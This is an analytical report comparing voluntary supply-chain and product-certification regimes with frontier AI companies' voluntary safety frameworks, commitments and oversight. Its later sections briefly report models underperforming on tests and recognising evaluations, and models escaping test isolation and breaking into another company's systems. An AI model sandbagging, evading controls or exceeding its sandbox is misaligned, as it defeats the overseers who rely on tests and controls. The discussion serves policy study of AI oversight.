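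The presumption is a response to the failure of audits. A letter from members of Congress of both parties, published by the Office of Rep. Chris Smith (2026), argues that it is necessary because nobody can carry out independent, trustworthy audits of working conditions in China. Buyers could send engineers to look at a building in Bangladesh, but a clean audit report from Xinjiang would prove very little because the alleged forced labour there is part of a state programme.

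US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had reviewed more than 18,000 shipments worth about $3.81 billion by early 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it stopped about 7,325 shipments, over 50% more than the year before, and released about 6.5% of them. McAllister and colleagues report 17,651 detentions and 10,959 refusals between October 2024 and April 2026, but CBP began to count each import transaction separately in January 2026, so these totals cannot be compared with the older ones.

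Stops also fell sharply during the record year. The Capitol Forum reported that CBP stopped an average of 365 shipments a month from January 2023 to September 2024, but only 240 a month after April 2025. If that rate held until September, CBP made 1,440 of the year's 7,325 stops in the second half and 5,885 in the first, or about 980 a month, four times the later rate. The law had not changed, but new tariffs may have taken up officers' time. If so, a company's risk of losing a shipment depended heavily on officers' other work.

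Little clothing has been detained, even though Xinjiang is a major cotton producer. Between June 2022 and September 2023, CBP detained $43 million of textiles, clothing and footwear, according to a letter from members of the U.S. Congress (2024). American imports of these goods were worth $184 billion in 2022 alone, so the detained share was below 0.03%. The share could be low because importers had stopped buying Xinjiang cotton, which would be a success that detention figures don't measure.

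But some suppliers found other routes into the United States. Reuters' *Firms linked to sanctioned Chinese cotton giant sell clothes to U.S* (2026) traced a ton of cotton shirts that reached Los Angeles in July to a manufacturer in Vietnam closely related to Esquel, a Chinese textile group under American sanctions. The 2026 letter to the government describes a significant expansion of Xinjiang's textile exports. The act has kept some goods out of the United States, but there is little sign that it has reduced forced labour in Xinjiang.

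### Does the law produce paperwork and drive buyers away?

Employers' groups argue that due diligence laws replace practical improvements with form-filling. In *Nationalen Sonderweg beenden* (2026), the German retail association HDE and other business groups complain that companies must document their efforts in minute detail. The Bavarian employers' association vbw says in *Sorgfaltspflichten in der Lieferkette* (2026) that companies act responsibly without excessive legal demands and that developing countries benefit from their business. If the law makes a poor country too risky to buy from, its workers may lose their jobs.

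The British statements and TotalEnergies' six plans support the first complaint. But writing reports is a small part of the cost. The German government proposed to abolish the annual report, and its bill (Bundesrat, 2025) estimates that this would save companies about €4.1 million a year in total, or about €800 each for roughly 5,000 companies. HDE says the bill would bring no noticeable relief because companies would still have to investigate and keep records. Its objection is therefore largely to due diligence itself.

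Paperwork is also more likely to be meaningless when nobody checks it, as with Gujarat's pollution audits. The German authority has already stopped reviewing companies' reports, according to DIHK's *Changes to the German Supply Chain Act*. Abolishing the reports would save a little money, but checking some of them against conditions at suppliers would make them more useful.

The boycott of minerals from eastern Congo is the clearest evidence that a law can drive buyers away. The American rule behind it singled out one region, whereas the French and German laws apply wherever a company buys, and the Guiding Principles advise companies to use their influence over a supplier before leaving. These laws could still drive buyers out of risky countries, because suppliers there cost more to check. But a company that expects little enforcement has little reason to leave or to improve its conduct,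 and strict enforcement might lead to more of both.

### Is liability the only way to reach companies that never volunteered?

Voluntary codes miss most companies, as Germany's survey found. A legal duty reaches even large companies that the public has never heard of and that have no brand to protect. Campaigners argue that companies outside voluntary schemes will change only if victims can sue them, but a law can put pressure on those companies without letting victims sue. Under the Uyghur act, any importer, whatever its size or reputation, can lose a shipment, although the act gives workers no damages.

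Liability also has limited reach in practice. The French law covers only very large companies, and claimants need money, evidence and time. The first award of damages came nine years after the law was passed.

A stronger reason to let victims and campaigners sue is that they can enforce a law after the government loses interest in it. In Germany, only the federal agency BAFA can impose fines under the supply chain act, and the economics ministry supervises BAFA. ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* reported in August 2026 that BAFA's supply chain department was meant to have 101 staff but had 83, of whom only 38 were checking supply chains. In an internal letter, the ministry had welcomed the use of the department's staff for other work. BAFA has also dropped proceedings over lesser breaches and will seek fines only in very serious cases, according to Handwerksblatt's *Ab sofort weniger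 Bürokratie beim Lieferkettengesetz*.

French courts issued their two most important rulings in the same year, because the claimants, like the unions in the Bangladesh Accord, did not need a ministry's support. A legislature can still take away the right to sue, but it has to do so openly.

### How the EU and Germany reversed course

The EU directive originally covered companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. In April 2025 the EU delayed the directive by a year. In February 2026 the EU raised the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, and the changes took effect on 18 March, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. The EU also delayed the duties again, removed the duty to adopt a climate plan, and dropped its common rules on liability to victims, who can now sue only where national law lets them.

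Germany's government wants to use the weaker directive to cut back its own act. A bill to end reporting and reduce fines had its first reading in January 2026, but parliament did not vote on it. *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026) reported that the governing parties agreed in July to copy the EU rules exactly, which would leave about 150 companies covered. Grabosch (2026), in a legal opinion for a campaign coalition, estimates that about 95% of the 4,800 to 5,200 companies now covered would drop out, leaving roughly 250. By early December the government was still preparing the change.

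The directive contains a clause meant to stop governments from using it to weaken existing laws, so campaigners may challenge the German plan in court. Initiative Lieferkettengesetz (2025), the coalition behind the opinion, adds that companies already facing complaints would escape the law. In Germany, the directive has become a reason to lower standards, though supporters had hoped it would raise them in countries without such laws.

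This is a problem for anyone who defends weak voluntary standards, including those AI companies write for themselves, as a first step towards law. Until 2024, the Guiding Principles seemed to support that view, as reporting rules led to duties to act and then to an EU-wide law. Mayer and Gereffi's point that companies may want the law to bind their competitors gave reason to expect this trend to continue. Nestlé, Unilever, Mars and several other companies did urge the EU in January 2025 not to reopen the directive, but they lost to politicians and business groups who wanted to cut companies' costs while the economy was weak.

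The reversal is only partial. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls the EU cuts a "massive rollback" but still considers the directive a landmark, because very large companies will have to do due diligence worldwide. Governments are still negotiating a binding UN treaty on business and human rights. Germany's government supports further talks, according to the Bundestag's *UN-Abkommen für Wirtschaft und Menschenrechte* (2026), even as it prepares to release most German companies from their existing duties.

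## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

AI companies have kept many of the promises that demand little of them and that outsiders can easily check. Most companies that promised to publish a safety framework have done so. These frameworks explain how a company will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Companies have a worse record on more demanding promises. When they revise their frameworks, they weaken far more of their existing commitments than they strengthen, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Most of the evidence concerns what companies write and disclose, so outsiders know much less about what they do.

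### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have people try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models, share information about risks, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

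The White House created no way to check whether companies did any of this. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers answered every question separately, agreed 76% of the time, and resolved their disagreements with their co-authors.

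OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, with an average just over 50%. Every company had described its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could have kept its promise and still scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting, and companies have good reason not to publish details of their security. But at least one company satisfied each of the three questions about model weights, so the others could probably have published something without making their weights easier to steal.

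High scores can also mislead. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, largely because those that did not make such media passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta passed the question on protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

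The scores cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. That would be a selection effect, like the one in Mexico, where forests that sought certificates were often already well managed.

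### What a safety framework contains

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies made a more specific promise to governments when they agreed to publish safety frameworks. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe these frameworks as commitments to take specified precautions if a model becomes dangerous in a defined way.

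A framework usually starts with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for action. One of Meta's thresholds is the ability to break into a well-defended company network from start to finish without human help. The framework then explains how the company will test whether a model has reached a threshold, and which safeguards the model will need if it has.

Some safeguards stop thieves from taking the model's weights, and others stop customers from misusing the model, for instance by filtering its answers. To address the risk that the model itself might act against its developer's wishes, the company needs evidence that the model will not do so, or that it could not do serious harm if it tried.

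In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that a framework should also commit the company to pausing development or release if it can't put adequate safeguards in place. Without that commitment, a company could find that its model is dangerous, fail to make it safe and carry on anyway.

By the time of that study, twelve companies, including the leading American developers, had published frameworks. Six others that had promised to, among them Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, had not. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but Zhang and colleagues report that in December 2024 both joined 15 other Chinese companies in promising to test their models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results, so it may have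 done more than outsiders can confirm.

### How much the frameworks promise

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues, of the research group SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100% and gave less credit for "may" than for "will". Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

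Nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their practices, so a low grade does not show that a company broke a promise. But AI companies could score much higher by copying one another. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%.

Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. They were much weaker on the points that would force a company to stop. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. Most said only that the company "may consider" a pause, or used similar language, and left the final decision to its executives.

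Several frameworks also have companies judge risk by comparison with competitors. Google DeepMind's allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. If one developer lowers its standards, others can follow without breaking their own rules. AI companies reply that a developer with fixed standards could lose out to less careful rivals without improving safety.

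These grades apply only to the text of the frameworks, so a company's score can be higher or lower than its practices deserve. SaferAI also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%.

### How the promises changed

Companies can rewrite their frameworks, so a company that has never broken its current rules may have relaxed them first. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, when it applied or how firmly it bound the company. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a companion document or non-binding section.

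That figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up only 48% of all changes. The count also gives a minor promise the same weight as a promise to stop training a model, so it cannot show whether the frameworks as a whole became weaker. It does show that existing promises are not very durable, since companies weakened, removed or moved about 43% of the commitments in the earlier versions across the twelve revisions.

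Zhu also checked whether each company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post, made each change clear to readers. xAI published no such accounts. The other companies did not clearly announce 64% of their material changes, including additions. They omitted 30%, and for the other 34% they named only the general type of commitment or gave too little detail to show how it had changed.

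Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened their safety commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at models that substantially sped up AI research, such as to twice the 2020 to 2024 pace. The next version dropped the figure and the dates, but the announcement described the company's thresholds as "sharpened".

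The pattern fits decoupling, but Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything. The people who write the announcements may be proudest of the new parts.

The 75% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, did much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Other Claude models that recoded a sample largely agreed on which changes were weakenings, but agreed less on which ones companies had clearly announced. The 64% figure also depends on how finely the changes are divided. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the share that companies had not clearly announced fell to 49%.

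### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, even if competitors did not do the same. Version 3 of the policy, released in February 2026, removed this promise.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that Anthropic stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. On this view, if the most careful company stops, less careful ones will build the most powerful models. The previous version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall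 danger and urge the US government to regulate.

Stelling and colleagues cite another argument for flexibility, which is that rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. If a bad test result would halt the whole company, its staff have a reason to choose an easier test or interpret the result generously.

Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told *Time* that if there is no fixed point at which a company must stop, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Stelling and colleagues note a related concern that if frameworks tie safety standards to competitors' behaviour, standards could fall across the whole industry.

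Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but it was equally true in 2023, when the company made the promise. A promise to stop alone matters only if the company keeps it while others continue. Keeping it had also become much more expensive. By September 2026, a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

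Anthropic explained the change publicly and at length, whereas Stelling and colleagues criticise xAI and Google DeepMind for not explaining their revisions. But Zhu found 86 material changes in version 3, and Anthropic did not clearly announce 58 of them and did not mention 27 of them at all. Of the 86 changes, 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 added one.

The changes Anthropic failed to mention included the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, its largest.

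### What companies have done

Evidence about conduct comes mostly from individual cases. In one of the clearest broken promises, xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the report in which developers usually describe their tests, although its framework promised to share such results. A draft of the framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The version xAI published that August omitted those thresholds.

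The best example of a company accepting an expensive delay for safety is OpenAI's pause in 2026. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. No law required this. Any delay is expensive for a company in a close race, and OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion at the time. The pause is therefore stronger evidence of caution than a passage in a framework, which takes almost no effort to write.

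However, the pause was short and came only after an incident. OpenAI was also under heavy pressure. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on 29 September, during the pause, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. OpenAI may have paused because it was worried about the model, because it wanted to reassure investors and politicians, or both.

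The pause weakens the argument that competition keeps any company from stopping alone, at least when the stop lasts only eleven days. It does not show that a company would stop for months while its competitors caught up, which is the situation Anthropic's old promise was meant to cover. It also does not show that OpenAI's written framework caused the pause.

### The September 2026 accord

In August 2026 the White House was preparing a voluntary process for reviewing powerful models before release. It planned to show the rules only to the companies that might take part, according to Fortune (2026), so nobody else could have told whether a company had followed them.

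The next agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was public. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 commitments and have published frameworks, did not sign.

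*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's four commitments. The accord gave no dates for them, but the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those deadlines.

| Commitment | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
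|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use | Announce a plan and timetable | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team | |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one | |
| An independent board committee that oversees the work | | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance |

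The controls must cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and prevent models from hacking into systems in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The accord calls for more than most signatories had promised in their own frameworks. In the versions that Stelling and colleagues graded, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia made no commitment to internal audits. Of the six frameworks, only OpenAI's gave a board committee a clear role in overseeing safety. Anthropic had promised an outside review about once a year, but only to check whether it followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

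The accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord states that turning its steps into laws and regulations "may make sense" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). For now, it adds nothing to companies' legal duties, although California can already fine a large developer for breaking the developer's own safety framework.

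The deadlines will let outsiders check whether each company has named an auditor and announced a plan, whereas the 2023 commitments mostly gave them nothing specific to check. But the deadlines are voluntary too, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

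## Where does the comparison between product certification and AI safety frameworks break down?

The comparison breaks down mainly over measurement. Satellites can show whether a certified forest is still standing, but no test can prove that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability, and a catastrophe would reveal which safety checks were worthless only after the harm was done. Companies also make some AI safety promises conditional on what their rivals do, whereas timber certificates have no such condition. The comparison holds up better for incentives, because any company that writes its own rules, chooses its own inspectors and can leave the scheme at any time faces much the same temptations.

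### A logging concession and an AI developer

The table compares a logging concession certified by the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) with a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models.

| | Certified logging concession | Frontier AI developer | Effect on AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes and changes the standard | The FSC's members | The developer | Harder |
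| Whether people know what good practice is | Largely | More for security and management than for model behaviour | Harder |
| What an inspector can see | Trees, roads and skid trails | Test results and company records | Mostly harder |
| What buyers want | Some want the label | Mainly a capable, reliable model | Harder for disasters, easier for everyday faults |
| Number of firms | Many, in more than 80 countries | About a dozen with frameworks | Mostly easier |
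| Speed of change | Slow | Month to month | Harder |
| Type of harm | Usually gradual and partly reversible | Possibly sudden and permanent | Harder |
| What the home state wants | Varies | Often speed | Mostly harder |

A forest manager who fails an inspection cannot rewrite the FSC's standard, but Anthropic can change its own safety policy. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can reject its advice.

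This difference makes AI frameworks weaker, but it has nothing to do with the technology. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry. Other AI leaders have endorsed the proposal.

Such a body would have trouble deciding what to require. Foresters know how to plan a skid trail, but AI developers are still working out how to make a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an aspiration and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

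The gap is larger for risk analysis than for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Stelling and colleagues find that a framework matching the best of the existing ones would score 39% on risk analysis and 75% on governance. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while some methods of risk analysis don't exist yet. A standards body could therefore write firm rules now about who may approve a release, but it couldn't write a checklist that makes a model safe.

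Anthropic has stopped listing specific controls for future models and prefers to ask for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. That may be sensible while the science is immature. But an inspector has more discretion when judging an argument than when measuring a road, so excessive leniency is harder to catch.

### What an inspector can see

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) explains why the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods don't transfer easily to AI, though people who want international AI inspections often point to the agency. The agency checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and its inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material. AI tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, since a different test might reveal it.

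The model can also distort the test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that some have underperformed on tests in experiments. Rost cites research in which models recognised tests with up to 80% accuracy.

The closest precedent is a factory manager who deceives auditors by preparing for an announced audit. An honest manager would solve that problem, but an AI company can be completely honest and still report a misleading result.

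In one way, AI companies should be easier to inspect than forests, because much of their work leaves a digital record. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. An outsider with access to such logs could check whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether managers overrode the results. The logs would be good evidence of how the company behaves, but not of how dangerous its models are. Such checks would also depend on access. Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep much of this information private and have more capable models in-house than the public can use.

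AI inspectors would also have to work quickly. A forest usually changes little between an FSC inspector's yearly visits. The best AI models improve significantly from month to month, so a yearly certificate might describe a model that the company has already replaced.

The rules change quickly too. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Many of the later changes were small, and one strengthened oversight by letting the trust request an outside review of the company's risk reports. But Anthropic also twice revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research but other problems kept overall progress constant. Revising a bad threshold is better than keeping it, but an inspector who began work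 in March could have had to apply a different rule by July.

The US Food and Drug Administration has dealt with a milder version of this problem in medical devices that use AI. It lets a manufacturer agree in advance on a range of future changes, and reviews the device again only if a change falls outside that range. Rost considers this a standout innovation. But most of these devices do one narrow job that reviewers can assess, and the agency had not authorised any device based on generative AI when Rost wrote.

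### Missing feedback from rare disasters

We know that credit ratings were too generous before 2008 because many of the borrowers later defaulted. Fortunately, there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, but without one it is very hard to tell whether an inspector who approved an AI system judged it well or was lucky.

Suppose inspectors estimate that each of 12 developers has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, when the true chance is 1%. If the risks are independent, the probability of no catastrophe in five years (12 × 5 = 60 developer-years) is 0.999⁶⁰, or 94%, at the inspectors' estimate and 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%, at the true rate. Five years without a catastrophe are more likely than not in both cases, so they would be weak evidence that the inspectors were right. The same mistake about 1,000 bonds would probably show within a year, because about ten borrowers would default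 instead of one.

Stelling and colleagues point out that older dangerous industries improved their safety practices gradually by learning from accidents. This approach fails if the first serious accident is global or irreversible. Without feedback from earlier accidents, a reckless company will also look faster and more successful than its careful competitors until the disaster happens.

Near misses can replace part of an accident record. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident in which the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Such a case can help investigators identify which controls failed. But to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, they would also need to know how often near misses become catastrophes, which nobody knows. Bengio and colleagues add that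 a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to judge how well current practices reduce risk.

Common harms leave a record. Criminals already use AI for scams and cyberattacks, so researchers could check whether models from companies with good ratings are misused less often in these ways. But a company that blocks scammers well may still be bad at noticing sabotage by its own model.

### A dozen companies

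AI's clearest advantage over timber or clothing is that inspectors would have far fewer companies to cover. Gap alone bought from more than 1,300 factories over ten years, while METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers with safety frameworks. Newcomers are rare partly because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. An inspectorate could realistically visit every frontier developer several times a year, and the developers could all meet in one room.

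Researchers could hardly measure the effect of an AI safety framework statistically, because a dozen very different companies provide no good comparison group. Agreements among a few powerful competitors also attract antitrust scrutiny, as soy traders in Brazil found.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) analyses a proposal in which developers would share an auditor and all pause certain work if any one developer's model failed the auditor's tests. This might look like competitors agreeing to restrict output, because one company's failure would reduce the others' production. A pause required by law would not have this problem.

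Even a handful of companies may fail to agree. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that the industry had discussed three proposals for controlling the pace of AI, and predicted that OpenAI would find it difficult to get all frontier developers to accept one. At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders publicly proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A regime needs to specify where the first limit is, who checks it and what happens to a company that breaks it, but OpenAI's leaders specified none of these, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

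### Promises that depend on rivals

A certified forest manager must protect streams even if the neighbours don't, and the certified forest keeps its trees even if the neighbours clear theirs. Anthropic argues that AI is different because the public faces the combined risk from every developer. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI has said it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

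Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar escape clause, which let the company lower the strong safeguards it had promised. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the 2026 version instead promises weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The table shows what this means for Anthropic's most capable future models when it has no clear lead.

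| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Earlier policy | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| All have strong safeguards | Keep the required safeguards or pause | Match the rivals, and delay if necessary |
| At least one is going ahead without them | May lower its safeguards | No promise to delay |
| The evidence is unclear | Keep the required safeguards or pause | No promise to delay |

The main difference is in the last row, which may well be the most common case. Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in situations its promises do not cover.

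The promise in the first row binds Anthropic only if it has strong evidence about every competitor with such a model. Suppose Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting that evidence for each safe rival. The chance of getting it for all of them is 64% (0.8²) with two safe rivals and 33% (0.8⁵) with five. A developer that publishes nothing about its safeguards could therefore release Anthropic from its promise, even if those safeguards are excellent.

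Conditional promises still have some merit. A company is more likely to keep a promise that never requires it to fall behind its rivals, and those rivals gain a reason to publish proof of their own safeguards. But if every company waits for the others' proof, none will act first. An inspector would also have to examine all the rivals to check whether one company had kept its promise, which a timber inspector never has to do.

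### Does the home state want restraint or speed?

Governments have both supported and undermined voluntary forest rules. Guatemala required FSC certificates for its concessions, while the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso withdrew tax breaks from companies in the soy moratorium. Bengio and colleagues report that governments increasingly see AI development as economically and strategically important, and may hesitate to slow their own companies if other countries don't do the same. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that both companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

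If Tim Bartley is right that domestic rules usually prevail over private ones, a framework that called for a long pause would be fragile in a country whose government wanted rapid development. But very few governments matter here. The United States produced nearly two thirds of the notable AI models of 2024, and China produced about a quarter. If both governments wanted restraint, they could cover most of the frontier, whereas a change to the Kimberley Process needs the consent of 60 participants.

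### Who could make developers comply?

Gap could make its suppliers improve because they needed its orders. Large customers might put similar pressure on an AI developer, but they mostly care about risks to themselves. A bank will avoid an AI agent that leaks its data, but it gets little direct benefit from refusing a model that might help a stranger build a weapon, because almost all of that harm would fall on other people.

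The same was true of people buying garden furniture, and campaigners still persuaded retailers to care about forests. But certified wood is as good as any other wood, while a company that refuses the most capable AI model may fall behind its competitors. Campaigners would therefore be asking companies for a larger sacrifice.

Cloud companies are more promising, because most developers need large data centres both to train models and to run them for customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses proposals for these companies to check who their customers are, as banks do, and to keep records and enforce rules. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and found that commercial technology already existed for 15 of them. This is evidence that cloud companies could police developers, but not that they do.

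Their power would also be weaker than ICANN's. A rival internet root is useless because hardly anyone consults it, but a rival data centre still works. None of the 20 methods would be adequate against a highly capable state that ran its own models. People can also retrain a model to remove its built-in controls, or run a published model on their own hardware.

The cloud and chip companies that could cut off a developer also have a conflict of interest. METR's list of developers with frameworks includes Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which run the largest clouds, and the chip maker Nvidia. Google would be policing its rivals, whereas ICANN does not sell domain names in competition with its registrars. If Google cut off a rival, the rival could reasonably suspect a commercial motive. Nvidia could threaten to withhold only future sales, because the chips it has already sold would keep working.

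Insurers can put pressure on nuclear operators, whose premiums may rise after a poor industry rating. Insurers would need a record of losses to price AI catastrophes, and none exists, although they could more easily price everyday AI failures.

Governments could require safeguards in their AI purchase contracts. Guatemala could insist on certificates because it controlled the land, but a government that needs a model for defence may care more about capability than safeguards.

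There is little public evidence that any of these potential enforcers has yet made a developer follow its safety framework. OpenAI has asked governments to require the companies that host and run AI models to secure their systems. Such a law would give hosts a clear duty to protect their own systems, but not to make developers keep their promises. Governments would have to add that second duty, much as American authorities made banks enforce the ban on internet gambling.

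### What carries over anyway

The older evidence is still useful mainly because several of its lessons concern the people who make and check promises, not the product. In Gujarat, auditors paid by the plants reported many illegal dust readings as just below the limit. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic changed its policy partly because it had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a costly threshold. In both cases, people had a reason to report a result just below the limit, though pollution and AI have little else in common.

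Decoupling doesn't depend on the product either, since an AI company can publish a policy in good faith and then give its safety staff too little time or authority to apply it.

AI companies already recognise the problem with paying their own inspectors. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers should not have a financial interest in the company, or depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and success. A reviewer that earned 90% of its income from AI companies could arguably still qualify. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups that will examine its models and safeguards, under rules that include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. These rules are better than those for most factory audits, but the company being examined still wrote them.

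AI developers can leave their safety frameworks as easily as the banks could leave theirs. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by a member of Anthropic's staff, notes that the company could always revise its policy, even though many people thought it had bound itself not to. Williams and Freund worry that other developers, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use its change as an excuse to weaken their own.

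These parallels support predictions about the direction of an effect but not its size. Paying auditors independently and rechecking their work made them more honest in Gujarat, but nobody can say how much the same changes would improve an AI safety review, where a second inspector cannot simply repeat a measurement as they could with emissions from a factory chimney.

The closest precedent also depends on the problem:

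| Problem in AI | Closest precedent | Where it stops fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Companies set their own targets | Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Researchers could check the banks against official loan records |
| Inspectors judge a future risk | Credit ratings | Defaults eventually exposed bad ratings |
| The company can hide bad conduct | Factory audits | Factories do not change their own behaviour during a test |
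| Restraint works only if rivals join | Amazon Soy Moratorium | Satellites showed who had broken the agreement, and compliance was cheap |
| States have a stake in the industry | Kimberley Process | Certificates covered goods that officials could stop at a border |
| A few firms share the risk of one disaster | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | A regulator could close an unsafe plant, and the plants were similar |

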